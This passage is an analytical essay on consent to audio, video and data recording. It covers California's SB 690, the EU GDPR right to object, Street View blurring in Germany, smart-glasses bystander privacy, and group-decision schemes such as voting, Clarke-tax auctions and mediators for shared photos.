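The strongest recent challenge to California's rule came from the state legislature. Senate Bill 690, which the state Senate passed 35 to 0, would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the ban on recording confidential communications and from the act's other main prohibitions.

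The bill's supporters were mostly worried about websites. Plaintiffs' lawyers had been suing businesses over ordinary tracking software under a section on pen registers, which are devices that log whom someone contacts but not what they say. The bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, counted about 600 such lawsuits in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later. At $5,000 per violation, most businesses settled.

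The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026), an analysis for a July 2026 hearing, pointed out that the exemption went far beyond websites and could cover any recording of a confidential conversation made for a commercial purpose. Those purposes included providing services and internal research for technological development. A note-taking company could have relied on the services purpose for its recordings, and might have tried the research purpose for training its models. The analysis also found that plaintiffs had used section 632 much less often than the pen-register section, and that section 632 cases often involved highly offensive intrusions.

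The bill's author agreed to narrow it. According to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), the version that Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 ends only private pen-register lawsuits over websites and apps. People can still sue over recordings made without everyone's consent. When he signed it, Newsom wrote that other old provisions of the act were also open to abuse by aggressive litigants, so lawmakers may try again to limit section 632.

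### Hold-outs

The most common practical complaint about requiring everyone's consent is that one person can deny the others a record, for a bad reason or for no reason. This becomes more likely as meetings get larger. Supporters reply that a refusal takes away nothing the others had before the recorder was introduced, and that they can still take notes. If each speaker has a claim over her own words, supporters argue, refusing to be recorded is no more obstructive than declining to be photographed.

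That reply works for a team that wants minutes, but it is a poor answer to somebody who cannot follow the meeting without captions. Supporters could extend the hearing-aid exemption to software that displays speech without storing anything, with little effect on the other speakers.

The complaint that one person can block everyone else applies to strict unanimity, which American statutes mostly don't impose. Where an announcement counts as consent, someone who objects can leave the meeting but can't block the recording. Supporters of requiring everyone's consent therefore have to choose between the two rules. Strict unanimity protects objectors who stay in the meeting, but it lets one stubborn colleague stop everyone else from recording. The announcement rule avoids that, but objectors must either leave or be recorded.

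### Chilled reporting

Project Veritas told the court that people change their story or refuse to talk when they are told they are being recorded. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, supported the challenge in court. FIRE (2024) says that journalists and animal-rights investigators have used recordings for decades to expose corruption. FIRE's *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* adds that Oregon lets people secretly film a conversation without sound, or publish a written recollection of it, which makes a ban on audio alone look arbitrary.

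The Ninth Circuit replied that reporters can still go undercover and write down what they hear. It cited Nellie Bly, who exposed conditions in an insane asylum, and Gloria Steinem, who worked as a Playboy Bunny. This isn't very convincing, because the court called recordings "uniquely reliable" in the same opinion, and a reporter without one is at a disadvantage if her subject denies her account. Chief Justice Warren had the same worry in *Lopez*.

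Exceptions for evidence of crime are a better answer. California's exceptions, as listed in *Kearney* in 2006, let a participant secretly record to get evidence that another person in the conversation committed extortion, kidnapping, bribery, a violent felony or obscene phone calls. A victim of domestic violence could also record with a court's permission. Under the bribery exception, a private citizen whom Lopez had tried to bribe could have taped him. Washington lets one participant record threats of extortion or bodily harm, and Oregon allows secret recording during a felony that endangers life.

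But these lists cover violence and threats much better than fraud, unsafe working conditions or a manager's insults, which whistleblowers and employees often need to prove. The exceptions can also fail on a technicality. Illinois's old law had one for people who reasonably suspected a crime against them, but when Melongo invoked it, the trial court refused to apply it because the court reporter she accused of forging the transcript was not on the calls. A broader test, like South Australia's, would help more people, but as *Potter* showed, the recorder has to guess in advance what it covers.

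### Clicking "I agree"

SB 690's sponsor also argued that asking for consent achieves little. It quoted Alastair Mactaggart, who sponsored California's consumer privacy law, as saying most people just click "I agree", and Ashkan Soltani, a former government technologist, on "opt-in fatigue". They were talking about websites, but people will probably respond the same way to a recording banner that appears in every meeting.

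Supporters can reply that asking for consent is easier in a meeting than on a website. A website may pass data to dozens of companies that the visitor has never heard of, while people in a meeting can usually see who is recording and ask them to stop. Even someone who barely reads a notice learns that a recording exists. SB 690's backers preferred to let companies collect data until a person opts out, but as the committee's analysis pointed out, that option is useless to someone who doesn't know about the collection.

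The reply is right about the recording itself. But section 632 doesn't require anyone to explain what a company will do with the recording, so a colleague who stays in the meeting after hearing "this call is being recorded" has agreed, at most, to being recorded.

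## The case for a right to refuse

Someone who wears camera glasses through a railway station can't tell everyone she passes that she is recording, let alone wait for their answers. The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, notes in *Smart glasses* (2026), its collection of regulators' views from the G7 countries, that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible. Supporters of a right to refuse would therefore let her record by default. Anyone affected could stop the recording, or have the data about them deleted, without giving a reason.

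A right to refuse leaves it to the people who mind being recorded to say so. Supporters think that most people don't mind, and that requiring everyone's consent first would forbid a lot of harmless recording only because nobody replied. They also have a good argument for not making objectors explain themselves, since a woman hiding from a violent former partner would otherwise have to tell a stranger about him to get her face out of a video.

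### Germany's objections to Street View

Google's Street View publishes photographs of streets and houses. Before it started in Germany in 2010, public resistance and negotiations with regulators led Google to let residents object in advance. *Aus den Augen, aus dem Sinn*, a guide by the HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection regulator, explains that any owner or tenant could have a home blurred, both on the website and in Google's original images.

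Google received more than 244,000 requests to block German homes from Street View, equal to about 3% of the households in the country's 20 largest cities, according to the news story *Google Street View Blocked by 244,000 German Homes*. Google could show the homes of the nearly eight million households that did not object. If silence had counted as a no, almost all of those homes would have stayed offline, including those of people who didn't care.

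Conditions were unusually good for a veto because months of public argument had warned everybody and a house can be found by its address. Refusing was much harder for people whom the camera cars had photographed in the street. Google blurred faces automatically, but anyone who wanted their whole figure removed had to write a letter giving the place and time and describing themselves, for example by their clothes, pram or dog. Google expected to find the right picture only in isolated cases, and it refused to tell people when it couldn't.

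Even for houses, the veto had gaps. Google warned that some homes would be visible at the launch despite their residents' requests, according to a BBC report reposted by PogoWasRight. When the cars returned in 2023, residents had to object again because their old objections did not cover new pictures, as *Google Street View* (2024) explains. The veto could also harm owners who had never asked for it, because Google deletes the original pictures and can't undo the blurring. Since July 2026 Google has required proof of address to prevent mistaken and abusive requests, according to Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner in *Neuerungen bei Google Street View* (2026).

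After this change, residents can still have their homes blurred without giving reasons, but they now have to show that the home is theirs, which prevents people from having a neighbour's home blurred as a prank. The law firm Noerr, in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, nevertheless treats the change as Germany's retreat from an excessive rule.

### What European law gives an objector

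The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, nearly grants a right to refuse. A controller, the law's term for anyone who decides why and how to use personal data, needs a legal basis for using it, and consent is only one of several. Article 6(1)(f) lets a controller rely on "legitimate interests" if it has a genuine interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people affected do not outweigh it. A company that passes this test can start using the data without asking anybody.

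Article 21 lets a person object to such processing at any time. The controller must then stop, unless it shows compelling grounds that override hers or needs the data for legal claims. She has to give grounds relating to her "particular situation", so the woman hiding from her former partner may still have to mention him. Only an objection to direct marketing, such as targeted advertising, is unconditional.

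The company also makes the first decision on whether its own grounds are compelling. Article 18 lets the objector demand that the company largely freeze the data while it decides, and she can complain to a regulator or sue if she disagrees with the answer. Article 17 entitles her to have the data erased if her objection succeeds or if the processing was unlawful from the start. It makes exceptions for free expression and, again, for legal claims.

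Two further provisions protect people who have not objected. Article 15 entitles a person to a copy of her data, and Article 20 lets her move data she has given one service to another. Under Articles 15(4) and 20(4), neither right may adversely affect other people's rights and freedoms. If one participant asks a company for a recording of a meeting, the company has to consider the other speakers, who may never hear about the request.

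Spain's regulator, the AEPD, applied this to AI transcription in 2026. Inside Privacy's *Spain's Supervisory Authority Issues New Guidance on AI-Based Voice Transcription* (2026) reports that a company may not refuse access to a recording merely because other people are on it, but should mask or anonymise them where necessary. Because a notice at the start isn't enough, the AEPD also expects a visible or audible sign throughout the session, which would reach latecomers too.

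### When a private user is responsible

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". The leading judgment on the limits of this household exemption is *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the same exemption in a 1995 directive.

Unknown attackers had repeatedly targeted František Ryneš's family home in the Czech Republic and broken its windows. He fixed a camera under the eaves that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. It recorded without sound onto a hard disk that overwrote old footage when full, and only he had access. In October 2007 somebody broke another window with a catapult. The footage identified two suspects, and he gave it to the police. One suspect then asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was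 lawful. The office fined Ryneš for filming people in the street without their consent, not informing them and not registering the system.

The Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not cover him. It read the exemption narrowly because the directive protects a fundamental right, and it stressed that the exemption covers only "purely" personal or household activities. A camera that covers even part of a public space points outwards from its owner's private setting. Letters and address books still fall under the exemption, even though they may concern other people's private lives.

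Losing the exemption did not make the recording illegal. The court noted that Czech judges could consider Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. He had to justify the camera to the people it filmed, as a company would.

Regulators disagree about when people who wear smart glasses lose the exemption. According to the CNIL, Britain's regulator and a former EU working party of regulators hold that wearers generally lose it when they publish a recording. Hamburg's regulator went further in a September 2026 report on Ray-Ban Meta glasses (PPC Land, *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*, 2026). It compared a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to someone operating a body camera, and concluded that the wearer needs a legal basis for each identifiable person she captures. Legitimate interests will rarely provide that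 basis, because the glasses can record covertly. The regulator thought a blind wearer who needs the glasses to get around might have a strong enough interest, depending on the case.

Noerr objects that *Ryneš* concerned a fixed camera filming one area continuously and indiscriminately, and that the GDPR's test, as worded, depends on the purpose of a recording, not its location. It notes that Sweden's regulator treats the glasses much like mobile phones. Noerr is right about holiday snapshots, since a rule based only on location would give every tourist with a phone the duties of a controller. Its argument is much weaker for glasses that keep analysing whoever comes into view, because they resemble Ryneš's camera more than a tourist's phone.

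A user who describes a friend's illness to a chatbot is doing something like writing a letter, so the GDPR's exemption for personal and household activities probably covers her. It doesn't cover the company that runs the chatbot. The friend could therefore object to the company's use of the information, but would probably have no GDPR claim against the user.

### Objecting to AI training

Hamburg's regulator thinks training changes this. Since 2025, Meta has used Europeans' conversations with its AI for training unless they opt out. The regulator concluded that a wearer who leaves the setting on loses the household exemption, because her data then serves a purpose of Meta's unrelated to her private life. She and Meta become jointly responsible for the data of everyone else she captures. If the same reasoning applies to typed conversations, a user who never changed a default setting shares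 legal responsibility for what a chatbot company does with her friend's diagnosis, which very few users would expect.

The regulator also concluded that legitimate interests can't realistically justify training on bystanders' data, partly because bystanders have no real chance to object beforehand. In May 2025, a court in Cologne let Meta rely on legitimate interests, but that case concerned public posts by registered adult users, whom Meta had informed and offered an opt-out. Meta does let outsiders object to training, but PPC Land reports that objecting does not work retroactively and is much more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out.

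The timing of a refusal matters more for training than for storage, because a company can delete a stored photograph at any time but may be unable to remove what a model has memorised. When Meta first announced in 2024 that it would train AI on Facebook and Instagram data, Hamburg's regulator urged users to object by 26 June (*AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook*, 2024). Meta then postponed the plan. People without accounts, whose faces and names appear in their friends' posts, were much less likely to hear of the deadline.

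The European Commission has proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that supports the article, the proposal includes an "unconditional right to object", so people objecting to the use of their data for AI would no longer need to give reasons. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that the article would make the right to object ineffective, because companies could read it as a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is lawful.

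The article is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position keeps legitimate interests as a basis for AI, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

An unconditional right to refuse would help Meta's registered users, who can change a setting. It would do less for a passer-by in somebody else's video. To leave her out, Meta would first have to find her in its recordings, which would probably require a picture of her.

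### Telling a camera not to record

The alternative is to stop the camera before it records. A person can remove a tag or a photo on a social platform only after the picture has been taken. Removing a tag cuts the link to her profile but leaves the picture online, so she must then ask the poster or the platform to take it down.

Researchers have designed several ways to refuse earlier. *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) reviews systems in which a bystander makes a hand gesture, carries a physical token, registers in a database or lets her phone signal her preference to nearby devices. In I-Pic, a research system from 2016, phones broadcast their owners' choices by short-range radio, and a cooperating camera edits out anyone who has refused. The phone and camera compare facial features under encryption,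 so neither the person's appearance nor her choice becomes public.

All of these work only if the camera is built to respond to them. In 2023 Corbett and colleagues knew of no headset that offered bystanders a way to opt in, and found such mechanisms almost only in academic work. A manufacturer has little reason to add one unless the law requires it, since its customers are the people wearing the cameras. Even a built-in safeguard can fail. Ray-Ban Meta glasses are supposed to disable the camera if the wearer covers the recording light, but Hamburg's investigators got round this with certain stickers and paint. They could also cover the light during a video and keep recording, because the glasses checked it only at the start.

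A person needs no equipment to say "stop recording." In a meeting, an AI note-taker could treat the phrase as a command from any participant. Smart glasses are harder to command this way. The investigators found that the Ray-Ban Meta's wake phrase worked almost only in the wearer's voice. This helps prevent strangers from switching on the assistant, but a bystander who wants the recording stopped has to ask the wearer, who can ignore her.

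A bystander may not know that there is anything to ask about. The investigators found the glasses' light practically invisible outdoors, and on the newer model it stayed off while the wearer asked the AI about the surroundings. The G7 regulators' collection includes a suggestion that small devices should broadcast a signal to announce themselves. A bystander's phone could then alert her or refuse automatically, even if she hadn't noticed the glasses. This is probably the most promising form of the veto for public places, but it protects only people who carry a suitable phone.

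### What a refusal reveals

Refusing can require people to reveal personal information. Cardea, one of the systems that Corbett and colleagues review, has bystanders set up a profile of their preferences or upload pictures of themselves so that a server can learn to recognise them. A person who doesn't want cameras to identify her would first have to give a recognition system pictures of her face. Street View's critics faced a milder version of this problem when they had to tell Google what they had been wearing and where. Even with the new proof of address, Saxony-Anhalt's commissioner warned residents to black out their names and account numbers and never to upload an identity document.

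A visible refusal also makes a person stand out if few others refuse. At Street View's refusal rate of 3%, a "do not film me" badge would draw attention to its wearer in most crowds. In a meeting, if only one colleague asks the note-taker to stop, she signals to everyone that she has something to say off the record or that she distrusts them.

Supporters can answer part of this with better design. Encryption like I-Pic's hides the preference, and a meeting tool could accept refusals privately and announce only that recording has stopped, though in a small team people will guess who refused. The surest protection is a default that nobody has to invoke, such as Street View's automatic blurring of faces. But such a default is no longer a veto, because it also covers people who would have been happy to appear, which a veto was meant to avoid.

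A right to refuse may have to extend to relatives' information. Iceland's Supreme Court, for example, let a daughter keep her late father's medical records out of a national database.

### When a wrongdoer refuses

In *Ryneš*, a man suspected of attacking a house used privacy law against the homeowner. He did not get the footage suppressed, because the police already had it and prosecutors relied on it. But if the law had let him delete any recording of himself without giving reasons, and he had acted quickly enough, there might have been no case against him. A strict veto would also have let the husband in *Potter* erase his confession as soon as he learned of the recording.

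European law has several answers. The exceptions for legal claims in Articles 17 and 21 let a controller keep evidence despite an objection. According to the CJEU's press release on *Ryneš* (2014), member states may also limit people's rights in order to help detect crime or protect others. A recording like the one in *Potter* would probably have fallen under the household exemption, and so outside the GDPR, while the woman held it privately, because she made it at home for herself. A criminal ban such as Germany's section 201 could still apply. The GDPR also gives rights only to people, not companies. The IAPP's *A view from Brussels* describes employees, some of them from labour unions, who use smart glasses to secretly record meetings and factory floors. The managers they film could object under the GDPR, but the company has no such right over pictures of its machinery.

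These answers depend on somebody weighing the objection, so the objector must give reasons and wait for a decision. A pure veto is quicker and requires no reasons, which also makes it easier to abuse. The problem is worst with signals that work at the moment of capture, because a camera can't detect whether a gesture comes from a frightened woman or from a man who is about to hit somebody. If every such signal blocked recording, a violent police officer could wear one to avoid being filmed.

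As a compromise, the device could seal the recording when someone refuses, so that only a court could open it and the company could not analyse it or train on it. The woman in *Potter* could then have kept her evidence, though she could not have played it to remind herself not to go back. The person refusing would have to accept that the recording still exists and trust that it would stay sealed.

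## The case for a group decision

One-party consent lets the person who wants a recording decide for everybody in it, and a veto gives the same power to the person who objects. Supporters of a group decision think neither person should have that power, because a conversation or a group photo is the work of everyone who took part. If four colleagues want minutes of a discussion and a fifth vetoes them, the four also lose the record of what they said themselves.

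Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci (2009), in *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks*, applied this reasoning to Facebook, where whoever uploads a photo chooses who can see it. They proposed that the people in the picture set its audience together as co-owners, though not in the legal sense. They ruled out blurring or cropping one person because that spoils the picture for the rest. Removing one person's side of a conversation causes a similar problem, since the remaining half is often hard to follow.

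### Being outvoted and reaching agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which decisions it will apply to. She considers both the harm she can expect from decisions that go against her and the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The expected harm is highest if any single member can act for the group. It falls as more people have to agree, and reaches zero only under unanimity, when she can block anything that would hurt her. The time and effort rise with the number who must agree.

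Suppose *k* of the group's *n* members must agree. If *E*(*k*) is a member's expected harm from being outvoted and *D*(*k*) is the burden of reaching agreement, her best rule is the *k* that minimizes *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*).

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock explain why agreement becomes so hard to reach near unanimity. If any four of six members can carry a decision, the others can refuse a member who demands a favour for his vote and turn to somebody else. If all six must agree, nobody can take his place, and he can try to claim the whole benefit for himself. Requiring slightly less than unanimity removes most of that power. Their example is a rule in some towns that lets a zoning exception go ahead unless 20% of the nearby property owners protest.

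This analysis does not favour a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason why either cost should change abruptly at the halfway point, so they thought 51% was hardly better than 49%. The best threshold depends on what is at stake. Being outvoted about recording a weekly planning meeting does little harm, so a low threshold will do. When a decision could badly damage one member, the expected harm stays high until almost everyone has to agree, so she would be sensible to insist on near-unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock were thinking of property rights, but the point applies equally to recording a meeting about an employee's sick leave.

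### Voting on photos

Most software for making privacy decisions as a group deals with photos on social networks. *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks* (Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen, 2013) describes a system in which everyone connected with a photo says who may see it and rates how sensitive it is, from 0 to 1. When someone tries to open the photo, the software works out how each person connected with it would vote and grants access if the share of yes votes is greater than the average sensitivity rating.

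Suppose five people appear in a photo and one of them doesn't want a certain viewer to see it, so the share of yes votes is 0.8. She gives the photo the highest sensitivity rating, 1, and the other four rate it 0.5. The average rating is 0.6, which is below 0.8, so the viewer gets access. Her refusal succeeds only if the average reaches 0.8, which would require the other four to rate the photo 0.75, or "high" on the system's scale. One person who strongly objects therefore can't block access unless the people who want to share the photo also consider it very sensitive.

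The owner of the page where the photo appears can also switch off this calculation and instead decide alone, require everyone's agreement or use a majority vote. This gives one person a lot of power, although the system is meant to share it.

The researchers built the system as a Facebook app called MController and tested it with 35 people recruited through university mailing lists and Facebook. On both likeability and sense of control, the average rating was at most 25% positive for Facebook's own photo controls, which participants rated first, and at least 80% positive for MController. (These figures are the upper and lower ends, respectively, of 95% confidence intervals.) But the researchers had invited participants to watch a video explaining the idea, and they asked for opinions right after a few set tasks. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people feel after losing a vote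 about a photo they care about.

*Detecting and Resolving Privacy Conflicts for Collaborative Data Sharing* (Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen, 2011) describes an earlier design by the same team. Instead of counting votes when people disagree about a group of viewers, the software estimates the privacy risk to those who object and the "sharing loss" to those who don't. Both estimates depend on how sensitive people consider the photo, how private they generally are, how many viewers are involved and how much people trust them. The software grants access if the loss outweighs the risk, using weights that the photo's owner can adjust.

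In all 30 simulated cases, this method scored at least as well as both Facebook's rule and unanimity. This was expected, because the score combined the same risk and loss that the method was designed to keep low. Thirty people also tried the method as an app and liked it better than Facebook's controls, giving it an average rating of 0.74 against 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both designs rely on people to rate sensitivity honestly, but people lose nothing by exaggerating. Anyone who wants to keep a photo private may as well give it the highest rating.

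### An auction

Squicciarini and her colleagues tried to solve this problem by making people pay for their influence. Users earn credits by uploading photos and by accepting the others in them as co-owners, and the new co-owners earn some too. When the co-owners disagree about a photo, each secretly bids what every option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. The system then charges what economists call a Clarke tax, which makes people pay for the effect of their own bid on everyone else:

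tax on a person = (the most the others could have gained without that person's bid) − (what the others gain from the winning option)

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal appear in a photo. Posting it is worth +10 credits to Ann, +4 to Ben and −12 to Cal, and keeping it private is worth 0 to all three. The total for posting is +2, so the system posts it. Without Ann's bid, the total would have been −8 and the photo would have stayed private. Her bid made Ben and Cal 8 credits worse off between them, so she pays 8. Without Ben's bid, the total would have been −2, so he pays 2. Cal's bid didn't change the outcome, so he pays nothing.

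| | Value of posting | Tax | Result after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | 8 | +2 |
| Ben | +4 | 2 | +2 |
| Cal | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Cal can't gain by exaggerating. If he bid −15, the photo would stay private, but he would pay a tax of 14 to avoid a loss of 12. Ann can't gain by understating her interest either. If she bid 9, her tax would still be 8, and if she bid 7, the photo would stay private.

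However, Cal bears the whole loss without compensation, because the tax goes to the social network. The network can't simply give him the 10 credits it collects, since he would then have a reason to exaggerate. A bid of −13.9 would still lose but would raise the others' taxes from 10 to 13.8 credits. (Even an honest Cal would get back only 10 of the 12 he lost.)

Buchanan and Tullock would call Cal's loss an external cost of the group's decision. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that economists worried about the costs that private individuals impose on others but overlooked those that majorities impose. If everyone has to agree, those who want the photo online can pay the others to accept it. Ann and Ben together gain 14, so they could give Cal 13 and all three would be better off. But Cal knows that the photo can't go online without his consent, so he could hold out for almost all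 of the 14. Most friends would also find it strange to haggle over an embarrassing picture.

Squicciarini and colleagues built the auction into a Facebook app called Private Box and timed its calculations with 2 to 12 co-owners. The calculations took at most about three milliseconds, so a computer can run the auction easily. It is much harder to tell whether people can put a number on their embarrassment.

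The tax also works only if people bid separately. If Ann and Ben agree to bid 20 each, the photo goes online and neither pays anything, because removing either bid alone would not change the result. Ulusoy and Yolum (2021) criticise the auction because users who cooperate closely can repeatedly ignore one person's privacy. They also doubt that people would bid on every post, a problem they had addressed in *PANO* (Ulusoy and Yolum, 2018) by proposing that software agents bid for their users under a modified Clarke tax. That would save Cal time, but his agent would still need an estimate of how much he minds.

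### A mediator

Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, add that people who have earned many credits could use them to get their way every time. Their program estimates how strongly each person feels from the privacy settings that person has already chosen, without using bids.

Take Alice, who doesn't want a certain viewer to see a photo. The program measures how close she is to each of her friends on a scale from 0 to 5. It then works out *S*, the sensitivity of the photo to her, which is how close a friend has to be before she will share it with them. It also works out *I*, the importance of this viewer, which is the gap between that level and her closeness to the viewer. Her willingness to give way is

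*W* = ½ × [(5 − *I*)/(5 + *I*) + (5 − *S*)/(5 + *S*)]

The program predicts that a person will concede if *W* is above 0.5. In Such and Criado's example, Alice shares the photo with friends at level 2 and above, but Bob, who is also in it, wants to show it to Eve and Frank as well. Eve is at level 1 for Alice, which gives a *W* of 0.55, so the program predicts that Alice will concede. Frank is at level 0, which gives a *W* of 0.43, so it predicts that she will refuse. Bob feels strongly only about Eve, his best friend. The program therefore shows the photo to Eve and not to Frank.

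When nobody feels strongly, the majority decides, and the uploader gets an extra vote if there is a tie. If only people on one side feel strongly, they get their way. If people on both sides feel strongly, the program refuses access. Anyone dissatisfied with the result can reject it and negotiate in person.

Such and Criado tested the program with 50 volunteers. Each looked at ten photos, imagined being a particular person in each one, and chose who should see it. The researchers' software then told the volunteer that others in the photo disagreed about one viewer and asked whether the volunteer would give way. Over the 500 cases, the mediator's predictions matched the answers most often, followed by a veto, majority voting, and lastly letting the uploader decide. The volunteers were often willing to keep a photo private because someone else wanted them to, which a majority vote does not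 predict.

The exact results call for some caution, because people may be more accommodating towards imaginary friends than towards real ones. Still, they pose a problem for supporters of majority rule. The most successful design takes a vote only when nobody cares much about the outcome. Otherwise it gives people who feel strongly something close to a veto, and a user who knew the formula could get that veto by keeping strict settings. An AI note-taker would also have no friend lists to work from, so it would have to ask the people in the meeting.

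### A meeting of six

In a simple model for comparing the rules, six people meet and the host wants to record. Each of the other five is willing with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The chance that all five are willing is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so in 41% of meetings at least one person would rather not be recorded.

| Rule | Meetings with a recording | Meetings that record someone unwilling |
|---|---|---|
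| One-party consent | 100% | 41% |
| Majority (four of six) | 99% | 40% |
| Veto, used by half of the unwilling | 77% | 18% |
| Unanimity | 59% | 0% |

The majority rule almost never prevents a recording here. The host needs only three more votes, so the vote fails only if at least three of the five are unwilling, which happens in fewer than one meeting in a hundred. When most people are willing to be recorded, a vote gives the unwilling person almost the same result as one-party consent, except that her colleagues also see her outvoted.

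The veto figures assume that half of the unwilling speak up, so each of the five people objects with probability 0.05. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Everyone is willing in 59% of meetings, so in another 18% of meetings, someone who minded but said nothing is recorded. If none of the unwilling spoke up, the veto would give the same results as one-party consent.

Independence means that knowing one person's answer doesn't help you predict the others'. That is rarely true of colleagues, because they react to the same topic. If the subject is redundancies, several may be unwilling at once. In the extreme case, all five are always willing or unwilling together. Majority voting and unanimity would then both allow recording in the same 90% of meetings and override nobody. The independent model therefore makes unanimity look more obstructive, and majority voting harsher, than they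 would be in a team whose members usually feel the same way.

The model also assumes that unwillingness strikes at random, when it may always be the same person who is unwilling. If one colleague never wants to be recorded and the other five always do, the team will record every meeting against her wishes under majority rule and no meetings under unanimity. The model leaves out pressure too. People who would refuse in private may vote yes when their manager is watching.

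### Whom a majority can bind

Buchanan and Tullock's argument for accepting a majority's decisions depends on people not knowing who will be outvoted. Someone who expects to win some votes and lose others can accept a rule that occasionally goes against her, because it also keeps other people's refusals from blocking what she wants. They even assume that everyone agrees to the rule at the start. If all six members of a team that meets weekly agree in January that four votes are enough to record a planning meeting, a member who loses a vote in March has already agreed to be bound by the result. She has much less reason to accept a vote that the host calls on the spot because he knows he will win.

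Even in a team, the argument fails if the same people always lose. Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has little relevance where lasting divisions make the winning side predictable and one side already has the upper hand. Their theory assumes equals, so it fits poorly when a team includes a manager and her staff or one permanent objector. Someone who joins later has not agreed to the rule, so the team would have to ask for agreement again or give her a veto until she agrees.

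A majority can appeal to joint production to justify only some uses of a recording. The team makes its decisions together, so a majority has a reasonable claim to keep a record of them. But if a colleague mentions her illness, that information came from her, and her voice is hers alone. The majority can't plausibly claim that it helped to make her voiceprint, so it has no better right than the host to let a company keep it.

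Strangers lack almost everything that makes a majority decision binding. Buchanan and Tullock themselves say that their reasoning breaks down for people who "do not effectively form a 'society'". Passengers in a railway carriage have not agreed on a rule, will probably never vote together again, and get nothing in return for being outvoted by someone wearing camera glasses. It is also unclear who should have a vote. Four friends at a café table can outvote the stranger sitting beside them, but they could lose if everyone in the café voted.

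Even social networks, which know who their users are, cannot always tell who should get a vote. Hu and colleagues warn that people who want to spread a photo could falsely tag themselves in it and outvote the people it actually shows. They propose that the owner check the tags, possibly with the help of face recognition. A camera in a public place has no tags to check, and using face recognition there to identify people creates the same privacy problem whether they get a vote or a veto.

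These problems will matter more as smart glasses become common. Gao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, cite market research showing that shipments of glasses without displays rose by 210% between 2023 and 2024, and more than doubled again in 2025. Their survey of 163 papers recommends seven directions for research, such as proactive assistance and lower energy use, but none is devoted to settling disagreements between the wearer and the people in view. The photo-sharing designs are a poor substitute because they decide who may see a picture after somebody has taken it, and glasses that analyse a scene as they record it would need a decision beforehand.

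Representatives could decide for people who can't vote, as members of Henrietta Lacks's family have done in helping make decisions about the genome of her cells. Some writers want democratic bodies to govern data about whole populations.

Neighbours are a harder case, because they live near each other for years and could vote on a common rule. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) describes the British case of Mary Fairhurst, who complained that her neighbour's Ring cameras recorded pictures and sound from her property. The cameras could record sound from up to 20 metres away, and in 2021 a court agreed that the sound recording was excessive.

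If Fairhurst's street had voted to allow such cameras, the vote would have had little authority over her. She could have known in advance, from where her house stood, that she would be the one recorded, while neighbours further away could vote for the cameras without being recorded themselves. A street could reasonably vote on a camera at its shared entrance, where everybody who votes also has to walk past it.

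## The case against relying on consent

A company could try to ask everyone in a meeting or on a street for consent, but it cannot ask everyone who resembles them. Suppose a note-taking company records ten thousand meetings with every participant's consent and learns from the transcripts how people talk in the weeks before they resign. It then sells employers a program that looks for the same signs in staff emails. A manager sees an employee's name on the program's list and gives her promotion to somebody else. She may never have attended a recorded meeting, in which case the consent of everyone who did gave her no protection.

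Critics of consent don't expect a better way of counting answers to consent requests to help when one person's data exposes others, because the people at risk often can't answer.

### Adam and Ben

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, develops this criticism from a real trial in which the FBI gave 19 companies and academic groups access to photographs of thousands of prisoners' tattoos to develop software that recognises them. Viljoen imagines that one company's software matches a prison photograph of Adam's tattoo to Ben, who has the same tattoo, and that the police detain Ben as a suspected gang member. A stronger consent rule would let Adam keep his picture out of the database. He would probably do so, which would help Ben, but only by luck.

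She then changes the story so that Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts pictures of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. The software company buys the site. Adam has now agreed to the collection and approves of the purpose, but Ben is in the same trouble. Paying Adam for his pictures, as some reformers propose, wouldn't help Ben either.

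Viljoen calls Adam's relation to the company vertical and his relation to Ben horizontal. Privacy law mostly regulates the vertical relation, for example by setting what the company must tell Adam. The horizontal relation connects two groups, the people who supplied pictures of such tattoos and the people who wear them. If Adam had kept his pictures to himself, the company could have used someone else's with the same result.

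The connection between Adam and Ben is one of Barocas and Levy's similarity-based dependencies, but Viljoen adds that companies have a financial reason to preserve it. Economists often treat harm to outsiders as a side effect of business, like factory smoke, which the owner would gladly eliminate if that cost nothing. A data company would want to keep the connection, because the ability to judge one person from another's data is what makes the data valuable.

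The people who agree to share data may also have little to fear from it. Millions of people let games and weather apps record their location. US immigration authorities bought such data and used it to find suspected undocumented immigrants in remote borderlands. Citizens who share their location with a weather app face almost none of that risk.

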